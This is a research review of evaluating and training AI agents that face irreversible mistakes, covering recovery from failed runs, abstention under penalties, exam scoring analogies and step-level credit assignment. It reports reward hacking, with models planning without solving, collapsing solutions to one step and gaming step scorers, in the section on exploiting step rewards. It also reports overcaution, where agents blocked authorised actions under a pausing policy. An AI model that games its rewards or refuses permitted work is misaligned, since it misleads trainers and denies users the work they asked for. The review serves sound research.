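Li and colleagues then trained monitors to decide when to advise the agent, using either judged step labels or measured outcomes as training data. Without advice, one agent completed 69.0% of the AppWorld tasks. It completed 71.6% with the monitor trained on judged labels and 73.4% with the one trained on measured outcomes. In these tests, the monitor read a finished run and rolled it back to a chosen step. Judged labels gave more than half of the improvement, and collecting them required no continuations. The two monitors' results differ by about as much as results vary between test splits,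 so the advantage of measured outcomes is uncertain.

### Inheriting a failed attempt

An agent that takes over a failed run inherits both the changed environment and the record of what went wrong. Letta's *Introducing Recovery-Bench* (2025) describes a test that separates the two. Letta had GPT-4o-mini, a weak model, attempt Terminal-Bench tasks, then had stronger models take over the runs it failed. The stronger models' average success rate was 11.2%, compared with 26.3% on the original tasks. Part of the drop may come from the choice of tasks, since the ones GPT-4o-mini failed were probably harder than average.

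That problem doesn't affect Letta's comparison of different kinds of inheritance. Models did best when they received only the altered environment, worse with a summary of the earlier actions, and worst with the full record. Claude 4 Sonnet led on the original tasks but came third at recovery, while GPT-5 scored 20.2% on the original tasks but came first at recovery. These models are long out of date, but the change in ranking is a reason not to use success from a clean start to predict how well an agent repairs mistakes.

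The early part of a failed run can also be worth keeping. *Lost in Recovery* (Bang, Park and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that use a desktop computer by mouse and keyboard. The researchers gave an agent up to five more attempts at tasks it had failed. It succeeded more often when it resumed from an earlier point in the failed run than when it started from scratch, and the advantage was greatest with few attempts. This held even when the researchers chose the earlier point at random, so a controller may not need to locate the mistake precisely.

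In that experiment the researchers restored the earlier state themselves, which agents seldom did on their own. EvoCUA-32B, the strongest openly downloadable agent they tested, returned to a good state less than 1% of the time when left to continue from an error. Explicit instructions to restore a particular state raised the average recovery rate across agents by about 18 percentage points. Full tasks are harder because the agent also has to continue correctly after recovering. With explicit recovery, Claude Sonnet 4.6's success rate on full tasks went from 70.3% to 71.8%, while EvoCUA-32B's fell from 54.9% to 51.6%. With only two trials of each, neither change is reliable.

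Results also depended on what the agent could see. Qwen3.5-9B completed 39.4% of tasks without explicit recovery. When it tried to restore an earlier state, it completed 44.3% if it saw only the history up to that state, and 40.5% if the history included the error. Bang and colleagues' result fits with Letta's, and with the success of giving agents old code changes without the old messages. An agent seems to do better with the useful work from a failed attempt than with the reasoning that led to the failure.

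### Cost and reach

Other researchers change a step before resuming the run. *CausalFlow* (2026) has a language model write several corrected versions of a step, runs the rest of the task after each, and holds the step responsible if any version leads to success. This needs fewer attempts than a value curve, but a lucky run can look like a repair. If an agent succeeds 44% of the time from a given point, at least one of three attempts will succeed about 82% of the time, even if the original step was harmless. *ReplayRCA* (2026), which also scores a diagnosis by whether acting on it works, notes that an effective repair need not be at the earliest cause.

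Value curves avoid that mistake, but they need too many continuations for routine scoring. Each run used 331, and about 55 of those checked the judges' labels, so a curve without the checks still needs about 276. Starting with fewer points lowers this to 230 with no loss of accuracy in simulations. The curves identify the point of no return more reliably than the exact step of the largest drop, especially in gradual failures, where several small drops are similar in size.

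The method also needs an environment that the evaluator can restore, which rules out real bookings. Even in software repair, where everything runs inside a container, about a quarter of the runs failed the replay check. The evidence so far comes from two models in one family, tested on one benchmark with the same scaffold. The main agent's 47 failures come from only 18 problems.

An evaluator who mainly wants to know whether one kind of action is reckless can compare the agent's success rate just before and just after it chooses that action, without measuring a full curve. In a simulated booking system, the action would be buying. To have an 80% chance of detecting the fall from 55% to 40% at the usual 5% significance level, the evaluator would need about 170 continuations from each point, spread over trips that look alike to the agent. With 87 from each, the evaluator would miss the fall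 about half the time.

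## Do models and people act differently when the scoring rule is announced?

Restart experiments measure what an agent does when it hasn't been told the penalty for a mistake. If agents adjust to an announced penalty, an evaluator could reduce reckless purchases by stating one in the instructions. Researchers have tested this mostly on single questions, by changing the stated penalty and checking whether the model still answers.

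### Penalties for wrong answers

In January 2026, Wang and colleagues published RiskEval, a test in which a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses a stated penalty and the reply "ABSTAIN" scores 0. The penalty L ranged from 0.1 to 100, so the confidence above which answering has a higher expected score than abstaining, L/(1 + L), ranged from about 9% to 99%. The researchers gave ten models, all since superseded, questions from GSM8K (school mathematics), GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) and Humanity's Last Exam (very hard questions from many fields). The models also stated how confident they were.

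The models kept answering almost every question, even at penalties where they should mostly have abstained. The table shows results for four models on Humanity's Last Exam, averaged over penalties of 10 or more. The researchers divided each score by 1 + L to make the penalties comparable, so a wrong answer subtracts between 0.91 and 0.99.

| Model | Average stated confidence | Decisions consistent with that confidence | Actual score | Score if it had followed its confidence |
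|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 89% | 40% | −0.517 | −0.169 |
| GPT-5-mini | 67% | 26% | −0.537 | −0.087 |
| GPT-5-nano | 51% | 19% | −0.688 | −0.004 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 91% | 15% | −0.853 | −0.169 |

A program that always abstained would have scored 0 and beaten every model, including the improved versions in the last column. The models were also badly overconfident on these questions. GPT-4.1-mini's stated confidence differed from its accuracy by 84 percentage points on average, so inaccurate confidence explains part of the loss. GPQA Diamond gives clearer evidence that the models failed to act on their own confidence. GPT-5-mini's confidence there was off by only 9 points, yet at high penalties it scored −0.181, when acting on that confidence would have earned 0.007.

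The prompt may have encouraged models to answer rather than abstain, because it asked for their "best answer" right after the scoring rule. Wang and colleagues also tried a version that told models to abstain if they weren't confident enough. This changed almost nothing, but that version still asked for a best answer.

The wording of the reply options can affect abstention far more than the penalty does. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested twelve versions of small open models on 1,000 factual questions. The prompt stated the threshold, so the models didn't have to work it out from a penalty. At a threshold of 75%, adding one line that limited the reply to an answer or "I abstain" raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91%. With that line, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% lowered the rate by 0.8 points. An evaluator who saw only the 91% might conclude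 that the models were abstaining because of the stated threshold, when they were reacting to the added line.

Moon then removed the need for self-knowledge by telling each model the probability that a candidate answer was correct and asking whether to give that answer or abstain. The models averaged 0.037 on a scale where 0 means ignoring the threshold and 1 means following it exactly. These models have only 3 to 8 billion parameters, and larger ones seem to do better. Moon notes that the four frontier models in the 2026 study by Kalai and colleagues abstained more as the threshold rose.

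*Answer, Refuse, or Guess?* (2025) varied the scoring from 1 point for a right answer and −8 for a wrong one to 8 and −1. If refusing scores zero, a model should answer only when it is at least 89% sure in the first case, but 11% is enough in the second. With four options, a blind guess has a 25% chance of being right, so it is worthwhile in the second case. According to Moon, frontier models refused more as the penalty grew but still fell short of the best policy. They chose better when the prompt made answering, estimating confidence and comparing expected scores separate steps.

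Models can respond to a stated penalty, but evaluators can't assume they will respond by the right amount. Kalai and colleagues argue that announcing the threshold would let one model be the best at every threshold. That requires the model to change its behaviour when the threshold changes, and most models tested barely do.

### A described temperament

Instructions can also describe a temperament instead of a payoff. In *Engineering Simplicity*, Zhu, Shah and Parkes (2026) had four older models bid in simulated auctions with three bidders, where the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. A bidder who values the item at $30 should bid $30, regardless of how they feel about risk. A lower bid can't reduce the price and may lose a profitable purchase, while a higher bid only adds wins that cost more than $30.

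The models bid $2.67 below their values on average. When the researchers told them to be risk-averse, giving the example of a bidder who would pay only $4 for an even chance of $10, the gap widened to $4.71. The instruction to seek risk mainly affected Claude 3.5 Haiku, which went from bidding slightly too little to bidding $8.40 too much. Under that instruction, the average size of the error across the four models rose only slightly, from $3.20 to $3.49. The effect of the risk-averse instruction was not significant in a stricter test that treated each model as a single observation.

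Explaining the payoffs also changed the models' bids in the auction study, so its results don't support the conclusion that models respond to a described temperament but not to a payoff. Telling the models that a bid decides whether they win, and not what they pay, cut the average error from $3.20 to $1.95, though this effect also failed the stricter test. The two studies also can't be compared directly, because RiskEval's prompts described every model as "a careful expert test-taker" and never varied that description, while the auction study didn't vary the size of a penalty.

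A better explanation may be that models respond more readily to instructions than to a number from which they must work out what to do. Responding strongly to an instruction can also lead to more mistakes. In a separate school-choice task, where ranking schools honestly is always best, the risk-averse instruction raised the error rate from 4.2% to about 19%.

### Agents told what each step costs

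Few experiments let a multi-step agent choose between gathering information and committing, state the penalty for each, and report what it does. Two come close, but neither includes an action that does lasting damage.

Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway*, gave agents up to eight actions to answer a question using a search tool. In some runs the tool had failed and returned only irrelevant paragraphs. The agents called these results useless 97–100% of the time, but most kept searching. After five useless results in a row, Claude Haiku 4.5 chose to answer on only 1 of 284 questions. When the researchers made it answer at that point, it was right on 114.

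In one condition, the prompt stated that each call deducted 0.05 points, a correct answer earned 1, and an unanswered question counted as wrong. In runs without the deduction, the smallest models had succeeded 15–17% of the time when they answered after five useless results, and at most 7% of the time when they continued. At those rates, two more searches would lose 0.10 points for an expected gain of no more than 0.07, so an agent should stop even if it had no chance of answering from memory. The small models still searched until the deadline. Claude Haiku 4.5 instead answered nearly every question, whatever the evidence. That worked well because a wrong answer scored no worse than no answer, but the same habit would be reckless when booking a non-refundable fare.

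In *Calibrate-Then-Act*, Ding, Tomlin and Durrett (2026) studied Qwen3-8B, a small model, on tasks where each check shrinks the final reward. In the simplest task, one of three boxes holds a prize, and the agent can guess immediately or look inside boxes first. If the chances are 60%, 30% and 10%, and each look multiplies the prize by 0.8, guessing immediately earns 0.60 on average. Looking in the most likely boxes first, until the prize's location is known, earns about 0.74. When the prompt gave the odds, the model followed the best policy in 94% of games if it could reason before acting and in 20% if it could not.

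The same model did worse when it had to judge the odds itself. In a programming task, it could test how a data file was formatted or simply run its code. It always tested first, even when testing carried a larger penalty than running the code. This was only mildly overcautious, because the model still solved 96% of the tasks. When the researchers supplied estimated odds for each format, it began to adapt to the penalties. Stating a penalty therefore seems to help most when the agent also has a usable probability to compare it with.

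Other studies state no penalties but show that agents can be either too hesitant or too quick to act. *Ask, Relax, or Act?* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2026) found that models often ask for clarification or propose changes to a request when they already have good reason to act. Yet *AgentAbstain* cites one study in which ten models asked too few clarifying questions, and another in which agents tended to invent missing details instead of asking for them.

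Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian measured both errors in the same agents, using 120 scenarios where an agent should pause and 24 where the user had authorised the action. Llama 3.1 8B paused in only 51% of the scenarios where it should have, but completed 92% of the authorised actions. Claude Opus 4.6 paused in 62% and completed only 29%. With a written policy of pausing before risky steps, GPT-4o paused in 83% of the scenarios where it should have, up from 53%, but completed only 1 of the 24 authorised actions, down from 19. The same policy improved both figures for GPT-5.4-mini and two Gemini models.

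Enforcing a rule in code worked more consistently than describing it. In the search experiment, a program that made agents answer after five useless results raised the average success of all four open models and Claude Haiku 4.5. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian's program, which checked for missing information and authorisation before each action, blocked at least 87% of hazardous tasks, while every agent still completed at least 75% of authorised ones. Such a program still needs reliable information. Moon applied the threshold outside the model, using recalibrated estimates of the model's chance of being right. When those estimates came from a different set of questions than the test, the method did worse at the 75% threshold than the simple "I abstain" line.

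People also have to choose between asking and acting. Grand, Pepe and colleagues (2025), in *Shoot First, Ask Questions Later?*, had 42 people play a version of Battleship with limited numbers of questions and shots. Some alternated between asking and shooting, while others gathered information before firing. Pairs who asked more questions tended to aim better, though this may be because better players asked more questions.

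### Negative marking in examinations

Examiners have long announced penalties for wrong answers. On a question with five options, the traditional rule gives 1 point for a right answer, −0.25 for a wrong one and 0 for a blank. The threshold for answering is then 20%, the chance of guessing correctly at random. A candidate who can rule out even one option has a 25% chance of being right and gains 0.0625 points on average by guessing, so leaving a question blank is rarely the best choice.

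Many candidates leave blanks anyway. Baldiga (2014), in *Gender Differences in Willingness to Guess*, gave people history questions from practice tests for US college admission. Everyone answered every question when there was no penalty for wrong answers. When Baldiga added a small penalty and presented the task as an admissions test, women skipped more questions than men who knew the material equally well, which lowered the women's scores. Chile's national entrance exam shows the same effect outside the laboratory. Coffman and Klinowski (2020), in *The impact of penalties for wrong answers on the gender gap in test scores*, found that the gap between women and men in skipped questions shrank by about 70% after the authorities abolished the penalty.

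A penalty of a quarter of a point made some people too cautious, while the models in RiskEval still took too many risks with penalties of 10 or more. In both cases, the score measured willingness to answer as well as knowledge. An evaluator who announces a penalty should therefore report the total score along with how often agents commit and how often they are right when they do.

Exam results are a poor guide to how much announcing the rule would affect agents. Candidates have practised under the rule and care about their marks, whereas the rule may never have appeared in a model's training. Exam questions are also separate, so a candidate who leaves one blank can still answer the next, while an agent that declines to buy a flight may have nothing left to do.

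### Patient management problems

Medical exams have tested people on a task much closer to an agent's. From the 1960s to the 1980s, they used patient management problems, written simulations in which a candidate chose questions to ask, tests to order and treatments to give. The candidate saw the result of each choice, often by rubbing away a covering on the page, and some choices led to a different branch of the case. Candidates couldn't take back a choice once they had seen its result.

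Experts gave each option a positive weight if it helped, zero if it made no difference and a negative weight if it did harm. The proficiency score was the candidate's total as a share of the highest possible total, and the efficiency score was the share of the candidate's choices that were helpful. Suppose a case has 20 helpful options worth a point each and 10 harmless ones worth nothing. An experienced doctor who recognises the disease after six helpful questions scores 6 out of 20 for proficiency. A student who chooses all 30 options scores 20 out of 20 and still gets 67% for efficiency.

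Scores of this kind rewarded thoroughness over efficiency, and experienced doctors sometimes did no better than people with much less training. The format also changed what people did. Norman and Feightner (1981), in *A comparison of behaviour on simulated patients and patient management problems*, found that candidates gathered more information from paper cases than from actors playing the same patients. A printed list of options reminds candidates of things they might not have thought to ask.

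The Medical Council of Canada replaced these problems with key-feature questions, which Page and Bordage (1995) describe in *The Medical Council of Canada's key features project*. A key feature is a critical step in resolving a case, especially one that candidates tend to get wrong. For example, if a woman in late pregnancy has painless bleeding, the doctor should suspect that the placenta is covering the cervix and avoid an internal examination, which could cause a dangerous haemorrhage. Candidates earn nothing for routine questions. The shorter format also let examiners include many more cases, which they needed because success on one case only weakly predicted success on another.

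With agents too, giving a point for every sensible check favours those that check everything, just as scoring by the share of checkpoints favours those that book everything. On the booking task, key-feature scoring would give credit for reading the visa rules before paying and for not buying a fare with invalid dates, but none for comparing a tenth hotel. The effect of printed options matters less for agents, because an agent usually sees a list of its tools in real use as well as in tests.

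Key-feature questions largely avoid the problem of early commitments. They mostly drop the branching and ask about a few decisions in a case the examiner controls, so a candidate who gets the first decision wrong can still earn full marks for the next. This makes the scores fairer to the candidate, but they no longer show whether someone who made the first mistake could have rescued the patient.

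## Training experiments: credit for the whole run or for each step

Telling an agent about a penalty may not change what it does. Training on the penalty is more direct because it adjusts the model's weights. The trainer has the model attempt a task, scores the attempt, and makes actions in high-scoring attempts more likely and actions in low-scoring attempts less likely. This works even if the agent doesn't know the scoring rule.

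### One score for every step

*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), now a common starting point for training agents. The model attempts the same task several times, and the trainer compares each run's score with the rest of the group. If R_i is the score of run i, its advantage is

A_i = (R_i − mean score of the group) / (standard deviation of the group's scores).

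Every step of the run gets this same number as its credit. In the four invented runs below, the scores have a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5.

| Run | First step | Second step | Third step | Score | Credit for each step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Checks the visa rules | Buys a valid fare | Books a hotel | 1 | +1 |
| 2 | Checks the visa rules | Misreads them and buys the wrong fare | Books a hotel | 0 | −1 |
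| 3 | Buys at once, and the dates are valid | Books a hotel | Sends the confirmation | 1 | +1 |
| 4 | Buys at once, and the dates are wrong | Books a hotel | Sends the confirmation | 0 | −1 |

GRPO makes the sensible check in run 2 less likely and the reckless purchase in run 3 more likely. Over many runs these errors tend to cancel out. If an agent buys at once half the time and has the success rates of the booking example, an immediate purchase gets an average credit of −0.30 and a check gets +0.30. But the credit for each immediate purchase is close to +1 or −1, so it takes about 43 of them before the average is twice its standard error.

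If the score is instead the share of checkpoints met, buying immediately gets positive credit on average, so GRPO would train the agent to stop checking.

Dividing by the standard deviation gives rare successes a lot of weight. If one run in eight succeeds, each of its steps gets +2.65, while each step of the failed runs gets −0.38. One lucky gamble on a hard task can therefore have a large effect on training. *Group-in-Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training* (Feng, Xue and colleagues, 2025) points out this bias and also considers a version without the division.

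If every run in a group fails, all the scores are equal and the model learns nothing from them. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) found in *TRCA* that this is common early in training. In their sample from a small model, 96.5% of runs failed and 85.6% of groups contained no success, but they judged 72.2% of the actions in failed runs to be informative in some way. The count is generous because it includes actions that the environment merely carried out as intended, but it suggests that using only a final score discards much of what the model could learn from a failed run.

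### Credit for single steps

Feng and colleagues' method, GiGPO, compares actions that different runs took from the same state. They tested it on ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks, and WebShop, a simulated online shop. Suppose one run opens the wrong product from a page of search results, goes back, opens the right product and buys it. Another run clicks "Next page" from the same results and never finds the product. GiGPO gives an action less credit the more steps there are between it and success. If each step multiplies the credit by 0.9 (an invented figure), opening the right product scores 0.9, opening the wrong one 0.73 and clicking "Next page" 0. The wrong click scores above the average of 0.54 because the agent went back and bought the right product, with only two extra steps.

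GiGPO adds this comparison to the run's GRPO credit. It needs no extra runs, because agents often return to the same page or room. But it may add little for an early commitment, because all runs of a task begin in the same state, and comparing their first steps mostly repeats the comparison of their final scores. The main difference is the discount, which penalises checking because it takes longer. In the booking example, with a discount of 0.95 per step, the comparison would favour buying at once if the check added 11 or more steps.

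Two runs can also reach the same page in different circumstances. *Matched-Context Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training* (2026) warns that grouping by repeated states can compare decisions made after different amounts of progress. For example, an agent on the search page faces a different problem if it has already bought a ticket.

AgentPRM, the learned scorer of Xi and colleagues, instead predicts the chance of success after each action (promise) and the latest change in that chance (progress). In training, it minimises

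(error in promise)² + β × (error in progress)²,

where β sets the weight on progress. To avoid running many continuations from each step, the trainer builds the target for a step from the scorer's own predictions for the steps around it. The real result enters at the last step and gradually corrects the earlier predictions.

On WebShop, Xi and colleagues used the scorer to guide a search that kept the eight best partial runs and tried eight next actions from each. A model with 3 billion parameters scored 76.0 with this search, compared with 54.5 when the scorer predicted promise alone. The search tries actions and discards the worse ones, which an agent can't do with a non-refundable purchase.

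As a training reward, AgentPRM has done less well. *ARCO* (Tian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used three sets of questions and two small models to compare it with Search-R1, which trains only on whether the final answer is right. AgentPRM was less accurate in five of the six comparisons. Its scorer stayed fixed during training, so its scores may have become less accurate as the agent changed.

Hindsight methods look back from a known result. Tan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, multiply the credit for an action by the ratio

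ρ = (probability of the action, given that the run succeeded) / (ordinary probability of the action).

The agent that buys at once half the time does so in only 36% of its successful runs, so the exact ratio is 0.73 for buying and 1.27 for checking. Tan and colleagues' method, HCAPO, estimates this ratio by showing the model the successful outcome and asking how likely each of its actions is given that outcome. It then divides each likelihood by the average for the run.

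HCAPO gives steps different credit only in successful runs. In a failed run the final reward is zero, and any ratio times zero is still zero, so HCAPO doesn't reduce the blame on the sensible check in run 2. In successful runs, it sets negative hindsight signals to zero to avoid punishing useful steps, so it can reduce the extra credit for a lucky purchase but can't turn that credit into blame. Zhang adds that knowing the outcome doesn't by itself separate luck from an action's real contribution.

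Other methods score steps against a written rubric. Lu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *ABSeeker*, trained an agent to answer difficult questions by searching the web. Before scoring, a language model works backwards from the known answer to find the clues that a good search should uncover. Each step of a run starts at 1.0, on a scale from 0 to 2, and gains or loses points as follows:

- Finding or confirming a correct clue: +0.8
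- Ruling out a wrong candidate: +0.4
- Dismissing a correct clue: −0.8
- Submitting the right answer: +1.0
- Submitting a wrong answer: −1.0

A reasonable search that finds nothing still scores 1.0, so the rubric doesn't penalize exploration. In one failed run, a step that linked an ingredient to the right skincare brand scored 1.8. A later step that abandoned the brand scored 0.2, and the wrong final answer scored 0.

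This protection weakens during training because Lu and colleagues rescale each score relative to others in the group, so a fruitless search can fall below average if other steps score well. They also pass discounted later scores back to earlier steps, so a step that finds a good clue still loses some credit for a later mistake.

The resulting 4-billion-parameter agent answered 37.3% of the questions in BrowseComp, a hard web-search benchmark, and 55.3% when it could also condense its growing record of the search. It beat other agents of the same size, but they were trained differently, so this comparison doesn't show how much the step scores contributed.

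Tian and colleagues' method, ARCO, writes a new rubric for each step. Its scoring model learns alongside the agent by minimising

(sum of the step scores − final reward)².

Making the step scores add up to the final reward ties them to the result without human labels for steps, but many different sets of scores have the same sum. A failed run of three steps could get +0.4, +0.3 and −0.7, or the same scores in reverse order. A step's credit is its own score plus all later scores, minus an average for steps at that position. For the first step, the scores add up to the final reward, so, as with GiGPO, the opening decision gets little more guidance than it would from the final reward alone.

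In all six of Tian and colleagues' comparisons, ARCO was 1.4 to 2.8 percentage points more accurate than the better of two outcome-only methods. Each test had 500 questions, so any one of these gains could be due to chance, but their consistency is encouraging.

### When later luck distorts the credit

Much of a step's apparent value may come from what happened afterwards. *AdaStep* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes two WebShop runs that correctly selected the same flavour of meat snack. One finished in 8 steps, and the other browsed further and finished in 23. GiGPO credited the same click with +3.33 in the short run and −1.51 in the long one. In a household task that required a cooled pot, four attempts cleaned the pot, which didn't help. One of them succeeded through later actions, and GiGPO credited its cleaning step with +4.13.

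AdaStep multiplies the step-level credit by a weight between 0 and 1:

w = (variance between actions) / (variance between actions + average variance within each action).

The variance between actions measures how much their expected results differ, and the variance within an action measures how much the result varies when the agent repeats that action. If later luck causes most of the variation, the weight is close to 0.

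For the first choice in the booking example, the expected results are 0.40 and 0.70, so the variance between actions is 0.0225. The average variance within each action is 0.225, which gives a weight of about 0.09. A lucky purchase would get +0.45 from the raw step comparison, although its true advantage is −0.15. The weight reduces this to +0.04, but AdaStep adds the reduced step credit to the full run-level credit, so the purchase still gets strong positive credit.

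The weight is also hard to estimate for rare actions. Wang and colleagues calculate it only if a group has at least two different actions with at least two results each. For most other groups they use a weight of 1, which worked best in their tests. So if only one run in a group makes an irreversible purchase, AdaStep applies the step-level credit at full strength, even though a single result is weak evidence.

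*Granularity-Adaptive Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proposes another rule, GACA, based on how surprising the agent's response was. Let c be the surprise of a response under the model's own probabilities, divided by the average for that run. The credit is

(1 − λ) × run-level credit + λ × step-level credit, where λ = min(1, 0.5 + 0.25c).

A response of average surprise gets a λ of 0.75, and one at least twice as surprising gets only step-level credit. The idea is that an uncertain model is more likely to be choosing between actions with different consequences. But a model can be confidently wrong. If an agent buys without hesitation, its purchase is unsurprising, so GACA relies more on the final score.

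GACA's developers compared ways of mixing the two kinds of credit on ALFWorld, using a model with 1.5 billion parameters.

| Credit used in training | Success on ALFWorld |
|---|---|
| Run-level only | 85.9% |
| Step-level only | 84.6% |
| Best fixed mixture | 93.1% |
| GACA | 96.9% |
| GACA's weights, shuffled among the steps of each run | 88.5% |

On its own, step-level credit did no better than run-level credit, but mixing the two helped. GACA's advantage over the best fixed mixture is less certain, because its main result comes from one training run and the developers chose the best-scoring version of the model using the same tasks on which they report its results.

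### Results on ALFWorld and WebShop

The next table gives success rates for Qwen2.5-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters. The GRPO and GiGPO rows are the original figures, as quoted in GACA.

| Method | ALFWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO (final score only) | 77.6% | 66.1% |
| GiGPO | 90.8% | 75.2% |
| HCAPO | 91.4% | 73.8% |
| AdaStep | 97.7% | 82.4% |
| GACA | 98.2% | 83.6% |

Adding step credit improved both results by at least 7 points. The four confirmations are not all independent, though, because the papers on HCAPO, AdaStep and GACA all report the same 66.1% for GRPO on WebShop and so seem to share one baseline. Wang and colleagues report a higher GRPO result of 80.5% on ALFWorld, which slightly reduces AdaStep's gain.

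The benefit also varies by model and task. When Wang and colleagues trained the smaller Qwen3-1.7B, GiGPO and GRPO both reached 71.1% on ALFWorld, but on WebShop GiGPO reached 64.6% and GRPO reached 38.8%. ALFWorld leaves little room for improvement, since GLM-5.2, a much larger model, reached 96.4% without this training.

Few researchers repeat the training to check whether such gains hold up. In Zhang's audit of 27 papers on agents and multi-agent systems, only 9 reported repeated training runs. Zhang also found no systematic study of whether a fixed amount of computing is better used for detailed credit or for more runs with a single final score.

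### How agents exploit step rewards

Step rewards give an agent more ways to score well without finishing its task. In *Stop Summation*, Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) trained models on mathematics with a scorer that judged each step of a solution. When they used the usual sum of step scores, training collapsed almost immediately. The scorer gave high scores to the opening steps, where the model described its plan, and low scores to incorrect calculations, so the model learned to plan without solving the problem.

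They replaced the sum of the step scores with the minimum, so a solution's value is the score of its worst step. Every step up to and including the worst one gets that score, and later steps get zero. Suppose a scorer gives 0.8 to each tidy booking step and −0.5 to buying the wrong fare. Under the sum, a run with the wrong purchase and four tidy steps scores 2.7, while a run that stops after one useful lookup scores 0.8. Under the minimum, the first run scores −0.5 and the second still scores 0.8.

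Using the minimum therefore prevents an agent from making up for a fatal mistake with high scores on later steps. But like a gate, it gives the agent no credit for limiting the damage afterwards. It could also favour agents that do very little, because a run with fewer steps has fewer chances of a low score.

With the minimum, Cheng and colleagues needed about 30% as many training steps to match the results of training on final answers. Their best model also used final answers for a tenth of its training problems. They still saw models shrink their solutions to one step or none, and had to change other parts of the training to prevent it. Even with final answers, training could collapse within five updates when the answer checker accepted long, repetitive solutions.

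That work was on mathematics, but designers of agent training have since faced similar weaknesses. TRCA's basic reward can credit an agent repeatedly for meeting the same condition, so its developers added a second reward that credits each condition only the first time it is met. This second reward is the increase in a running total, the same form as a potential-based bonus. But the total does not return to zero at the end, so a failed run keeps its credit for the conditions it met, as it would with checkpoints.

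In ARCO, the scoring model could write meaningless rubrics whose scores happen to fit the final rewards. To discourage this, Tian and colleagues penalise the model for moving too far from its original wording.

*Self-Credit* (Yin, Yin and colleagues, 2026) has the agent cite the steps that provided important evidence, and gives those steps extra credit in successful runs. Because an agent could game this simply by citing every step, the method also compares citations across runs of the same task. A step gets a larger bonus if at least two successful runs cite it and no failed run does. It gets no bonus if both kinds of run cite it, and extra blame if at least two failed runs cite it and no successful run does.

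On BrowseComp-Plus, a search benchmark with a fixed collection of documents, Self-Credit beat the strongest other training method by 8.5 points with one model and 5.6 with a larger one. The test had 83 questions, so these gains are about seven and five more correct answers.

### Caution and reversible mistakes

All of these comparisons use success rates, accuracy or task scores. A higher success rate could mean that the agent checks more often before buying or that it gambles more skilfully. To tell these apart, researchers would need to count wasted purchases, checks and refusals before and after training. According to Zhang, how to credit "safe but suboptimal" and "risky but informative" actions is underexplored.

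Some indirect evidence suggests that the way credit is assigned affects how cautiously agents act. Zhang cites RAGEN, a study in which agents trained only on final results settled into repetitive, safe behaviour. Yin and colleagues expected their extra blame for repeated failures to discourage exploration, so they reduced it as training went on. Neither example shows how an agent would treat an irreversible action.

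Short test tasks make this hard to study. According to Zhang, researchers have tested these methods on runs of 5 to 30 turns, while software agents often take 50 to 100 or more. ABSeeker, which appeared after the period Zhang covers, allows 200 steps, so length is becoming less of a limitation.

Longer runs don't necessarily contain lasting mistakes. A web search changes nothing, though ARCO's agents could waste the three to six searches they were allowed per question. In ALFWorld, an agent that cleans a pot by mistake can still cool it. In WebShop, an agent can leave a wrong product page, and a purchase ends the task, so a bad one has no later steps to affect. GiGPO depends on agents returning to earlier states, which an irreversible action may prevent.

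Customer-service tasks are a better test, because a wrong cancellation can be permanent. Zhang reports that TARL, a training method in which a language model judges each turn, raised the pass rate on τ-bench by more than 6%. But τ-bench doesn't score harmful failures below harmless ones, so the higher pass rate doesn't show whether the trained agent did less damage.
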